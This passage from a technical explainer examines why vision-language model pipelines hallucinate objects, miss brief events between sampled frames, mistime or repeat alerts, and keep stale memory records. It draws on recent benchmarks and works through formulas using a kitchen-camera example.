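Chytas and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call a fading memory of the image. They compared the model's probabilities for each next token with and without the image, and the difference fell almost to zero after about 40 tokens. By then, the text already written influenced the next token far more than the image did. Part of that drop would occur in any model, since grammar alone determines many words in the middle of a sentence. But the comparison also suggests how one mistake leads to others, because a hallucinated taxi in the first sentence makes a hallucinated driver more likely in the third.

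Another explanation is that models mention large, obvious objects first and difficult ones last. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by asking for the smallest and least obvious objects first, and hallucinations then occurred much earlier in the caption. Length is therefore not the only cause, and a short answer about a hard object can still be wrong. The kitchen camera's fixed questions avoid long captions, but the question about the keys remains difficult.

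### Weak perception or a leading question

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors of perception from errors caused by a question's wording. They generated 124 scenes, each with an unexpected object present and an expected one removed. To test perception, they asked a neutral question about the unexpected object and showed the model close-ups of it. To test the effect of wording, they kept the full picture and put a false statement before the question, ranging from "I suspect there is no" such object to "I am certain".

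| Model | Recognition in close-ups | Resistance to misleading statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |

The best possible score in both columns is 100. InstructBLIP, from 2023, recognized objects in close-ups about as often as GPT-5.2, but hardly ever answered correctly when given a misleading statement. A single accuracy figure would hide that difference. The first column counts only denials of objects that are present as errors, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100.

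The statements in this test also come from the prompt rather than the model's training, so they are not language priors in the usual sense. A builder can remove them by rewriting the prompt, which is easier than removing expectations the model learned in training.

### When an expected part is missing

*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that expectations can override an image in fairly recent models. It uses 118 photographs of familiar things, each with an essential part erased, such as the engines of an airplane. An image-editing model made most of the edits, and people checked all of them. Ten VLMs then classified the erased part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering in a fixed format.

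Either of the first two answers was correct for the original photographs, but only "not visible" was correct for the edited ones. The researchers also repeated the test on the edited images with a simulated detector result, which was always a correct "not found" for the part. They gave the model this result either before it first answered or afterwards, when they asked it to answer again.

| Model | Part recognized in original | Absence noticed in edited image | Absent part called "clearly visible" | Absence noticed, detector result first | Absence noticed, detector result afterwards |
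|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% | 22.9% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 70.3% | 27.1% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 24.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 25.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 52.5% | 46.6% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 49.2% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
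| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 29.7% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 16.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

The models recognized the part in 93–98% of the originals but noticed its absence in only 44–75% of the edited images. The high scores on the originals show little by themselves, since a model that always answered "clearly visible" would have scored 100% on the originals and 0% on the edited images.

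Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the fewest absent parts, but it also labeled an absent part "clearly visible" least often. It answered "visible but hard to see" for 39.8% of the edited images. A pipeline that treated this answer as "unclear" and sent the case to a person would get fewer confident errors from Claude than from any other model in the test, but people would have to review many more cases.

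Even when the correct detector result came first, every model still scored below 75%. When it came afterwards, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored above 75%. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' expectations are deeply embedded. But discounting a detector can be reasonable. The models had no way to tell that the simulated detector was perfect, and the real detector OWLv2, at its default setting, found only 47.4% of the parts in the original photographs, so "not found" would often have been a mistake.

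A model can ignore a detector result given in its prompt. If a detector is reliable for one particular part, code can apply its result directly instead. OWLv2 would not have been reliable enough for this. When the researchers lowered its threshold so that it found 80.5% of the parts in the original images, it was right about only 41.5% of the edited images.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 notice the absences either. It noticed 65.3% of them with reasoning turned off and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. A 27-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned on easier images of this kind scored 42.5%.

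The test is small and deliberately difficult. With 118 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so most differences between neighboring models mean little. People selected the photographs by hand, and an airplane without engines is much rarer than a kitchen without a kettle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8% on an older hallucination test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all replaced the models in the table, and there appear to be no published results for their successors, so the rates shouldn't be applied to GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. The test is most relevant to inspection tasks, such as checking whether a machine still has its safety guard. For these tasks, a pipeline's builder can make a similar set of photographs by removing the part.

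### Remedies that need access to the model

Some remedies change how the model selects words. The best known is contrastive decoding, which favors words that the image makes more likely. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. The method of Ren, Yu and colleagues, NoLan, runs the model once with the image and once without it, and computes

new score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without image)

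where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that "pan" scores 2.0 with the image and 1.5 without it, while "kettle" scores 1.8 and 0.3. The model would normally prefer "pan". With α = 1, "pan" gets 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 and "kettle" gets 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3, so "kettle" wins. An earlier method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), uses a distorted image instead of no image.

On POPE's random set, a version of NoLan that adjusts α for each token raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.1%. But the 83.3% baseline sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reported 87.1% on the same set with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The settings may have differed, but the match suggests that much of the gain is possible without contrastive decoding.

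The same paper found that VCD mainly makes models answer "yes" more often:

| POPE set | Decoding | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, random objects | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| COCO photographs, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA photographs, companion objects | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA photographs, companion objects | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

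Answering "yes" more often improved results where the model had said it too rarely and worsened them where it had already said it too often. In July 2026, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reached a similar conclusion about free descriptions, attributing the improvement to a secondary rule rather than to the contrast itself. The rule discards unlikely tokens, which brings the output closer to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is therefore a sensible first option for builders, and some providers of closed models also allow it.

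Other methods leave the answer unchanged and look inside the model for signs of hallucination, such as how much attention it gives the image when it writes a word. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared seven of these methods on six open-weight VLMs, using a score on which guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. The best method averaged 81.3. A method that only assumes later words are more likely to be wrong averaged 79.7, without using the image or the meaning of the caption.

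When the researchers replaced the image with a blank gray one, two attention-based methods worked almost as well on LLaVA-1.5, so they were barely using the picture. Both fell close to chance when the model described small objects first. The 12 detectors that Hsu and colleagues tested also wrongly flagged between 14% and 80% of the mentions that don't claim an object is in the image. Different signals can complement one another, and Chen, Yang and colleagues got their best results by combining all seven signals with word position.

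ReCo adds a small trained layer that mixes the image back in before the model selects each word. It reduced the share of InstructBLIP's long captions that mentioned an absent object from 37.2% to 28.4%. Some of this improvement came from the captions becoming 23% shorter. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell only from 12.2% to 10.6%. At the shortest caption length limit, ReCo made both scores slightly worse. The model's own weights stay fixed, but training the added layer is a step towards fine-tuning.

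### Remedies for users of closed models

A user who can only send images and questions has fewer options. *MIRAGE* suggests one of the simplest, which is to have code check before each call that the request contains an image and that the image isn't blank, and stop if either check fails. This completely prevents the model from inventing descriptions of missing or blank images.

Prompts should not suggest an answer. "Where is the pan?" implies that there is one, whereas "Is there a pan on the burner?" does not. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that stronger false statements in the prompt generally made models deny the presence of more objects that were there, with the largest effects on open-weight models. Neutral wording does not always prevent hallucinations, though. The question in *MissingBench-Verified* was neutral and offered "not visible" as an answer, but the models still reported seeing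 parts that were missing.

Cropping the image around the relevant area makes small objects easier to recognize. In *DO-Bench*, most models denied the presence of fewer real objects as the view narrowed from the whole scene to a close-up. The published figures for one older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, imply that it denied 19% of the objects in close-ups when the question was neutral. In the full scene, it denied about 74% on average across one neutral and three misleading versions of the question. That gap combines the effects of cropping and wording, so it is an upper limit on the effect of either alone.

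Cropping helps less with hallucinated objects. Guo and colleagues let three models crop the edited photographs and adjust their brightness and contrast. The share of absences detected rose from 70.3% to 75.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 47.5% to 51.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and stayed at 48.3% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. With so few images, even the two increases could be due to chance. In one case, a model's correct crop clearly showed an airplane without its horizontal stabilizer, but the model concluded that the crop had cut the stabilizer off. A fixed camera allows better cropping, because the builder can choose the crop in advance and state in the prompt that it contains the whole hob.

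There is less evidence that asking a model where an object is reduces hallucinations. None of these tests measured the effect of that request alone, and a model that invents an object can presumably invent a position for it. The main benefit is that code can crop the image at the stated position and have another model identify what is there, without revealing the first answer. In the closest measured example, the robot system of Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke, a VLM checked each of a detector's boxes this way. Precision rose from 0.49 to 0.64, while recall fell from 0.43 to 0.36.

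## Missed events

A household gets a warning about an event only if a frame shows it, the VLM recognizes it, and the pipeline reports it in time. If the chances of these steps succeeding are 50%, 80% and 90%, the household is warned about 36% of events. A better model can't recover an event that no frame shows. Capturing more frames could, but it may not help if the model misreads the frames it already has. A pipeline can also lose an event after recording it, but that is a memory fault.

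### Events that fall between frames

Suppose a camera takes one frame every T seconds and an event lasts d seconds, where d is shorter than T. A frame catches the event only if the event starts within the d seconds before that frame. If the event is equally likely to start at any moment, then:

- Chance that a frame catches it = d / T
- Chance that no frame catches it = 1 − d / T

If d is at least as long as T, at least one frame always catches it.

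Zhang (2025), in *The Escalator Problem*, gives the example of a model that accepts 64 frames from a five-minute video. The frames are 300/64 ≈ 4.7 seconds apart, so a one-second event falls between frames about 79% of the time.

| Length of event | Missed at one frame per 10 s | Missed at one frame per 4.7 s | Missed at one frame per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 98% | 96% | 80% |
| 1 s | 90% | 79% | 0% |
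| 2 s | 80% | 57% | 0% |
| 5 s | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The kitchen camera takes a frame every ten seconds, which is often enough to catch a pan that stays on a lit burner for ten minutes. But if someone takes two seconds to pick up the keys, the camera misses it 80% of the time. The keys are beside the kettle in one frame and gone in the next, with no record of who took them.

It takes at least two frames to tell which way something moved, and an event shorter than the frame interval T never appears in two. If an event's duration d is between T and 2T, the chance that it appears in two frames is d/T − 1. At one frame per second, a 1.5-second movement always appears in at least one frame but appears in two only half the time. Questions about several brief events are harder still. In the 64-frame example, three unrelated one-second events would all be caught only about 1% of the time.

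The formula also assumes that the timing of events is independent of the timing of frames. A warning light that flashes every ten seconds could flash between the kitchen camera's frames every time. Slightly varying the interval between frames would prevent this.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, measured how much evidence remains after sampling. They wrote 1,000 questions about short videos, each depending on a brief event, such as an object falling or a message flashing on a screen. For 300 of the questions, they marked every event needed for the answer. These 609 events had a median length of 0.54 seconds. The formula predicts that sampling at one frame per second misses an event of that length 46% of the time. The actual loss was larger. People who inspected the frames that five models had received found clear evidence of only 42–44% of the events. A frame can catch an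 event without showing it clearly, and the models' limits of 50 or 64 frames spread the frames further apart in longer videos. Sampling at up to eight frames per second raised the share of events with clear evidence to 90–97%.

### Choosing frames by their content

More frames cost more time and money, so another approach is to choose them better. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, describe a method called InfoShot, which needs no training for the task and works with any VLM:

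1. An existing image model converts the video's frames into vectors.
2. Code splits the video into shots at the points where the frames before and after differ most. It makes half as many shots as the number of frames the VLM will receive.
3. From each shot, code picks one typical frame and one that stands out from its neighbors and from the rest of the shot.

The researchers tested it by inserting flashes of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds into 8,000 videos and allowing one frame for every two seconds of video. Evenly spaced frames caught 10–19% of the flashes, depending on the type of flash, compared with the 5–10% that the formula predicts. InfoShot caught 84.7% on average, ranging from 65% for flashes that covered only a small part of the picture to 98% for flashes that filled the picture in colors that matched the background.

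The VLM still had to recognize what the frames showed. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the content of the flash rose from 30.8% with evenly spaced frames to 65.3% with InfoShot.

The gain on real footage was much smaller. On videos of crimes and violence, at one frame every ten seconds, InfoShot raised the share of events caught from 60.6% to 63.8%. Many of these events last long enough for evenly spaced frames to catch them. The inserted flashes also suit InfoShot unusually well because it detects abrupt visual changes, whereas a person leaving a pan on the hob changes the picture very little.

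Choosing frames by content can miss events that evenly spaced frames would include. When Liu and colleagues gave models 64 frames per video, evenly spaced frames included 582 of the 609 events. One content-based method included 567 and another 559 to 562, and neither consistently improved the answers. Content-based selection is therefore most useful when only a few frames are allowed and the event looks very different from its surroundings.

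InfoShot is also harder to use with a live camera, because it compares frames across a whole video before choosing any. A live system would have to record short segments and run InfoShot on each one after it ends.

### Events the model misses in plain view

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the *Moment-Video* questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five. Its score then leveled off, at 36.3% for eight frames per second and 36.6% for sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B improved much less, from 24.1% at one frame per second to 25.7% at sixteen. The best of the 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, while people answered 84.3% of a sample correctly.

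These scores are low partly because the grading is strict. About three quarters of the questions have no answer options, and a model gets credit for a multiple-choice question only if it picks the right answer in every order of the options. People didn't have to answer correctly in every order, so comparing the models with them is somewhat unfair to the models.

The inspection of frames separates sampling from perception. At eight frames per second, the inspectors judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions for four open-weight models. The models answered only 21–32% of those correctly. The next table compares this with the questions for which the frames at one per second lacked the necessary evidence:

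| Model | Correct when the evidence was absent (1 frame per second) | Correct when the evidence was sufficient (8 frames per second) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 20.5% | 21.2% |

InternVL did about as well without the evidence as with it, but the two columns cover different questions, and those in the first column may have been easier to guess from context. A fairer test asked the same 300 questions with and then without the frames that showed the events. Without those frames, Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, and InternVL's from 20.7% to 13.0%. The models do use the evidence, but even with it they get most answers wrong.

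Part of the problem is locating events in time. Liu and colleagues asked three models to state when the relevant events began and ended. The models received at least one frame from about 97% of the events, but located all the necessary events for at most 10% of the questions. Accuracy was also lower on longer videos. Seed-2.0-Pro scored over 41% on videos under 20 seconds but only 4.8% on videos over three minutes, though only 21 videos were that long.

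The way a system supplies video to the model can matter as much as the choice of model. Seed-2.0-Pro scored 39.6% when its provider's own method processed the video and 24.0% when given at most 64 stills, taken at one per second. The cheaper Seed-2.0-Lite did slightly better with the stills, at 33.1% compared with 31.3%. A builder who tests a model by uploading clips but sends it single frames in deployment may get a very different error rate.

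### Counting repeated events

Natural videos differ in many ways at once, so Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, generated simple ones in which they controlled everything except the model. Each lasts 24 seconds and shows up to twelve events of one kind: a ball hitting a wall, a shape blinking, or a display switching states. The events occur at rates from one every two seconds to four per second. Gemini 3.6 Flash received the videos at one frame per second and had to count the events. The researchers called it reliable at a given count and rate if it counted correctly in at least eight of ten videos.

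The model reliably counted up to twelve changes of state at rates of up to one per second, but it could not reliably count even one blink. Overall, it counted correctly in 37.1% of the state videos, 19.6% of the ball videos and 6.4% of the blink videos.

Sampling probably explains much of this difference. A display that changes state stays changed, so a later frame still shows that something happened, whereas a blink between two frames appears in neither. Builders can therefore ask about lasting results instead of brief actions. A camera that takes a frame every ten seconds will rarely capture someone opening a drawer, but its frames can show that the drawer is open.

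When at least five events occurred at 2.5 or more per second, Gemini got 0.2% of the counts right and recovered 18.1% of the events. No model could have done well at one frame per second, since twelve events at four per second would span only about three frames. Gemini mostly missed events rather than inventing them. It reported 28% as many events as occurred, and about 71% of its timestamps matched real events.

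Sampling the ball videos at four frames per second raised the share of correct counts from 19.6% to 29.3%. But the times the model gave for the events rarely matched the true ones, and their score on a measure combining precision and recall fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. Baskar and colleagues conclude that extra frames can improve the count even when the model hasn't followed the events. Another possible reason for the poor timing is that the model received stills instead of its usual video input, which may have made it harder to assign times even to events it had noticed.

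Changing the prompt made no difference, with every version scoring between 19% and 21%. In a further test, the researchers supplied only three frames around each bounce. Accuracy rose to 68.6% and was nearly perfect for up to five bounces, but it fell to 57% for eight and almost to zero for ten or more. This task was easier because the number of frames revealed the number of bounces. A pipeline that has to count events should therefore have the model judge short stretches of video and use code to keep the total.

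### Which way the escalator is moving

Even continuous motion can be difficult for models to detect. Zhang showed models a video of an escalator and asked which way it was going, which a blind person would need to know before stepping on. The models identified the escalator but gave the wrong direction, described a static scene or responded that they couldn't tell.

Zhang blames sampling, because single frames of a moving escalator look almost identical. The repeating steps make this worse, since they look the same in both frames if the escalator advances by one step between them. Moving up and moving down also produce the same picture if it advances by half a step. The frames have to be close enough together that the escalator moves less than half a step between them.

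The paper, from August 2025, gives examples of failures but no error rate, so it doesn't show how often models made this mistake or whether current models still do. The results from *Moment-Video* suggest that sampling frames closer together would not fully fix the problem. A pipeline could instead use conventional software to measure how patches of the image move between frames and pass the direction of movement to the model as text.

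### Deciding when to speak

In most video tests, a person asks a question and the model answers it. A monitoring system receives its instruction once, such as "tell me when the water boils", and then has to decide at every moment whether to speak, using only the frames that have arrived so far.

In *Em-Garde*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) score these decisions by comparing when the system spoke with when it should have spoken. A response counts as correct if it falls within two seconds of a time when the system should have spoken. They calculate precision and recall from these matches, and measure delay as the time between an event and its report.

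Recall and precision scores from tests with different time windows are not comparable, because the window determines which responses count as correct. Suppose a system should speak at 40 and 90 seconds, and it speaks at 41, 60 and 95. With a two-second window, only the first response is correct, so recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/3. With a five-second window, the response at 95 seconds is also correct, so recall rises to 2/2 and precision to 2/3.

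The simplest way to build such a system is to ask a VLM at every step whether the event has happened, and have code send a message when the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Some tests can mislead because they score the individual answers instead of the change. Zheng and colleagues show one video from a test called OVO-Bench for which a model said "yes" at every step. It was right at three of the five scored moments (60%), but its answer never changed, so the code would never have sent a message. The problem extends beyond this video. Two models that answered more than half of such questions correctly averaged only 4.8% and 14.0% on a combined score for precision and recall when the researchers scored the timing of their responses.

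Em-Garde avoids asking a large model the same question at every step. When the instruction arrives, a VLM translates it into a few visible signs, such as "vigorous bubbling" for boiling water. A smaller model then converts each sign, and every new two-second clip, into vectors. Code measures how similar they are and triggers a response if

similarity now − similarity one step earlier > θ

for any of the signs, where θ is a fixed threshold. A larger model then checks the moment and writes the message. A lower threshold misses fewer events but causes more false triggers. The rule looks for sudden increases, so a change of scene can set it off, and an event that develops slowly, such as a pan beginning to smoke, may never raise the similarity fast enough.

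On three OVO-Bench tasks, the system's recall was between 47% and 55% and its precision between 15% and 40%. The combined score averaged 31.0%, compared with 20.5% for the next best system, which has results for only two of the tasks. Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned the model that writes the signs. With an unmodified model, the score was 24.0%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the design of the pipeline.

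### Recall bought with interruptions

*ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants for smart glasses. The assistants had to notice, without being asked, information worth saving, such as a label or a sign; appliances and other objects that change state, such as a running tap; and objects that someone puts in a new place. Every second, each model received the ten most recent frames and returned either a message or nothing. A message counted as correct if it came close enough to the right time and a language model judged its meaning similar enough to that of the reference message.

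| Model | What it had to notice | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | Information worth saving | 1.9% | 79.5% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Information worth saving | 29.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Changes of state | 14.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Objects in a new place | 13.2% | 32.3% |

Inkling-Small had the highest recall, but only about one in 53 of its messages was correct, so the wearer would probably switch it off. MiniCPM-o interrupted far less but missed 91% of the events. Qwen3.6-27B's result was the best balance of precision and recall that any of the 13 models achieved on any task. The only proprietary models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, so the test doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

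In a harder version, the models had to start a tracking tool when an event began and stop it when the event ended. In one clip with seven events, Gemma4-31B started 111 tracks of one second each. Another model made 39 calls for two events. But when models with reasonable recall tracked an event correctly, they named the right object and outcome in their closing message 87.8% of the time on average. Their main weakness was judging when events began and ended, which code can partly correct, for example by joining tracks of the same object that are only a second apart.

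### Early, late and repeated warnings

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, present P³IBench, a test of timing in which models monitor everyday activities, traffic, crimes and people carrying out tasks. For each moment at which a model should respond, the score is

correctness × e^(−0.05 × seconds early or late) / number of responses

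where correctness ranges from 0 to 1. If there are several responses, the best one counts. A correct warning at exactly the right time scores 1, one that is ten seconds off scores 0.61, and the same warning sent three times scores 0.20.

The researchers calculate the score in two ways. One gives no credit for a response that comes before the first target, while the other compares each response with the nearest target and so gives credit for early ones. The difference is largest for traffic accidents:

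| Model | Accident score, no credit for early warnings | Accident score, credit for early warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 56.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.2 | 68.8 |
| JoyVL | 19.7 | 50.6 |
| MMDuet2 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are out of 100. Qwen3-VL-8B's score more than doubled with credit for early responses, so many of its warnings came early. Early warnings are useful to a driver if the model has detected the danger, but a model that warns too readily could get the same score. Running the model on uneventful drives would help to show which explanation is right. GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest average across all tasks, at 46.6 with credit for early responses.

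Late responses were common too. GPT-5.6-Luna's typical delay was 2.5 seconds for accidents, 9.6 seconds for crimes and 24.7 seconds for everyday events. These figures exclude events that got no response, so a poor system can look fast. JoyVL's typical delay for accidents was only 1.3 seconds, but it gave no warning in 79% of the periods when it should have, and MMDuet2 gave none in any of them.

A system can also score points by never responding. MMDuet2 never responded in the task of reporting when an object disappears, but it scored 26. This is presumably because nothing needed reporting in about a quarter of those videos. Builders should compare any monitoring system with one that never responds and one that always raises an alarm.

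Some models instead gave repeated warnings. Qwen2.5-VL-3B responded three or more times in 53 of 100 accident periods. Its accident score, with credit for early warnings, was 21.3 and would have been 71.4 without the penalty for repetition. The penalty is harsh for a fire alarm, since three warnings are much better than none, but repeated messages about minor events soon become a nuisance. Repetition also multiplies false alarms, because a reflection that looks like a flame in one frame will often look like one in the next.

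Ordinary code can stop most repeated alerts by sending one message when an alarm condition begins and no more until the condition has clearly ended. Blocking all alerts for ten minutes after the first would be riskier, because a false alarm about the hob could then block a real one.

Raising the frame rate does not reliably fix bad timing. When Cui and colleagues doubled the rate from one frame per second to two, the accident score with credit for early warnings fell from 41.8 to 30.0 for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 50.6 to 38.8 for JoyVL.

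### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The kitchen system checks 8,640 frames a day. Suppose that one of them shows a real emergency, that the VLM recognizes an emergency 80% of the time, and that it wrongly reports one in 1% of the other frames. If every report causes an alert, then on an average day:

- Correct alerts = 1 × 0.80 = 0.8
- False alerts = 8,639 × 0.01 = 86.4
- Precision = 0.8 / (0.8 + 86.4) = 0.9%

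Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, although the VLM classifies 99% of frames correctly. The household would get a false alarm every 17 minutes on average and would soon ignore every alert.

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 48% |

For rare events, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Even at one false alarm in 10,000 frames, about half the alerts would be false. Raising recall from 80% to 100% would barely reduce that share, because it would add only 0.2 correct alerts a day.

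Precision can be much higher on test clips than in use. The everyday clips in *ProactEgoMem* contain 1,242 events in 16 hours, or about 78 an hour, because the researchers chose clips in which something relevant happens. A model with the same error rates would have far lower precision in a quiet kitchen, where such events are rarer. Testing on a few dozen clips of emergencies can't reveal this problem, because measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of uneventful frames.

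### Requiring frames to agree

One way to reduce false alarms is to send an alert only after several frames in a row show the event. If errors in different frames are independent, two false reports in a row have a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The cost is that the VLM also has to recognize a real event several times in a row:

| Rule | False alerts per day | Recall, event in 1 frame | Recall, event in 3 frames | Recall, event in 6 frames |
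|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 86 | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Two frames in a row | 0.9 | 0% | 77% | 97% |
| Three frames in a row | 0.009 | 0% | 51% | 82% |

For an event that lasts a minute, and so appears in six frames, the two-frame rule removes 99% of the false alarms and loses about 3% of the real events. It misses every event that appears in just one frame. The rule therefore works for detecting a pan on a burner but not a fall that is over in a second, unless the camera can detect a lasting result, such as a person on the floor.

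The table assumes independent errors, which is too optimistic for a fixed camera. If half of false reports are followed by another in the next frame because the same reflection is still there, the two-frame rule produces about 43 false alerts a day instead of 0.9. A VLM may also miss a fire in every frame because it mistakes a pale flame for a reflection, and then no voting rule will detect the fire.

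Requiring too many frames in a row also causes missed events. The kitchen's original rule requires thirty. If a VLM is right 80% of the time on each frame, the system would have less than a 1% chance of sending a warning during a ten-minute event. Requiring any 20 of the last 30 frames instead would raise the chance of a warning by the thirtieth frame to 97%. Independent false reports at a rate of 1% would almost never reach 20 out of 30.

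Requiring several frames to agree also delays detection. If the VLM classifies every frame of the event correctly, a rule that needs k frames in a row has an average delay of (k − ½) × T, plus processing time, where T is the time between frames. With frames ten seconds apart, the average delay is 5 seconds for one frame, 15 for two and 295 for thirty. A delay of about five minutes is acceptable for an unattended pan, where the household wants to allow for someone stepping out briefly, but not for a fire.

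A pipeline can shorten the delay by taking frames faster after the first report. If the kitchen system took two extra frames at one-second intervals whenever the VLM reported a fire, it could require all three frames to agree and still send an alert about two seconds after the first report. At 86 false reports a day, this would add about 172 calls to the daily 8,640, or 2%. But frames taken one second apart are more alike than frames taken ten seconds apart, so the VLM is more likely to repeat an error. Checking the first report another way, such as with a heat sensor, would avoid that problem.

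## Stale memory

A pipeline can record an event correctly and still give a wrong answer later because the world has changed since. The kitchen system gave a wrong answer about the keys because someone had carried them out of view, and a more accurate VLM would not have prevented this error. The pipeline has to detect when a record is out of date or allow for the possibility that it is.

### Why pipelines keep records outside the model

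A model used as shipped retains nothing between calls, so the pipeline has to supply any past information the model needs. Resending old frames soon takes a lot of tokens, since the kitchen camera alone takes 8,640 frames a day. Text records are shorter but leave things out. Chaudhari, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Never Look Back*, had GPT-5.4 answer multiple-choice questions about first-person video. With 48 frames, it used about 9,600 tokens per question and got 44.4% right. With text records of the objects in the video, it used about 2,000 tokens and got 38.5% right. With only the question and the options, it got 33.8% right.

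Records stored outside the model also survive a change of model, and a person can read and correct them. Code performs four operations on them:

- Writing adds a record, such as "keys: beside the kettle, 08:10:00", after the VLM's answer passes the verifier.
- Retrieval finds the records relevant to a question, by name in a small store or by comparing vectors in a large one.
- Replacement overwrites a record when a newer one about the same object arrives. If a household has two similar sets of keys, one set can overwrite the other.
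- Deletion removes a record without putting a new one in its place.

Deleting an object from memory is the hardest update to get right because it requires evidence that the object is gone, and an object missing from a frame may only be hidden behind something else.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

Suppose that an object moves at random times, at an average rate of r moves per hour, and always ends up somewhere new. The chance that a record is still right t hours after the last sighting is

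e^(−r × t)

For keys that move four times a day, r is 4/24, or one sixth. After three hours, the chance is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

| Time since last sighting | Keys, moved four times a day | Umbrella, moved once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | 99% |
| 3 hours | 61% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 37% | 96% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 93% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 87% |

The keys' record falls below 90% after 38 minutes, while the umbrella's takes almost 18 hours. A single age limit for all objects would therefore be too long for some and too short for others. Each new frame renews the records of objects in the camera's view, so those records hardly age.

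Real households are less random than this. Few people move their keys at night, so a record from 23:00 is probably still right at 06:00. People also put things back. If half of all moves leave the keys beside the kettle, wherever they started, then a three-hour-old record of "beside the kettle" is right 80% of the time (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5), and its accuracy never falls below 50%. A builder can estimate these rates by having someone record the keys' location several times a day for a few weeks.

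### Maps that change as the robot looks around

OK-Robot scanned each room once and never updated its map. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMem*, built a successor that revises the map as the robot moves. The map again consists of small cubes. Each stores its position, a vector describing its appearance, the most recent image that showed it and the time of that image. Whenever the robot takes a picture with depth measurements, code does two things:

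1. It works out where in the room each visible point lies and assigns the point to the nearest cube. This either fills an empty cube or updates the vector, image and time of an existing one.
2. It works out where every stored cube should appear in the picture and how far away it should be. If a cube should be in view and within 2 m, but the camera measures a surface farther away in that direction, code deletes the cube.

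For example, the map may contain a mug 1.2 m from the camera. If the camera now measures a wall 1.8 m away in the same direction, the mug must be gone, because it would have blocked the view of the wall. Cubes behind a closer object stay in the map because the camera can't see them. The limit is 2 m because depth measurements become unreliable at longer range. The rule could still delete a correct record, for instance if the depth camera measured the wall through a drinking glass.

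When a user asks for an object, code finds the best-matching cube and runs an object detector on the latest image of that cube. If the detector doesn't find the object, the robot treats the object as missing and explores, favoring places it hasn't seen for a long time or that resemble the request. OK-Robot would have driven to the closest match even if the match was poor.

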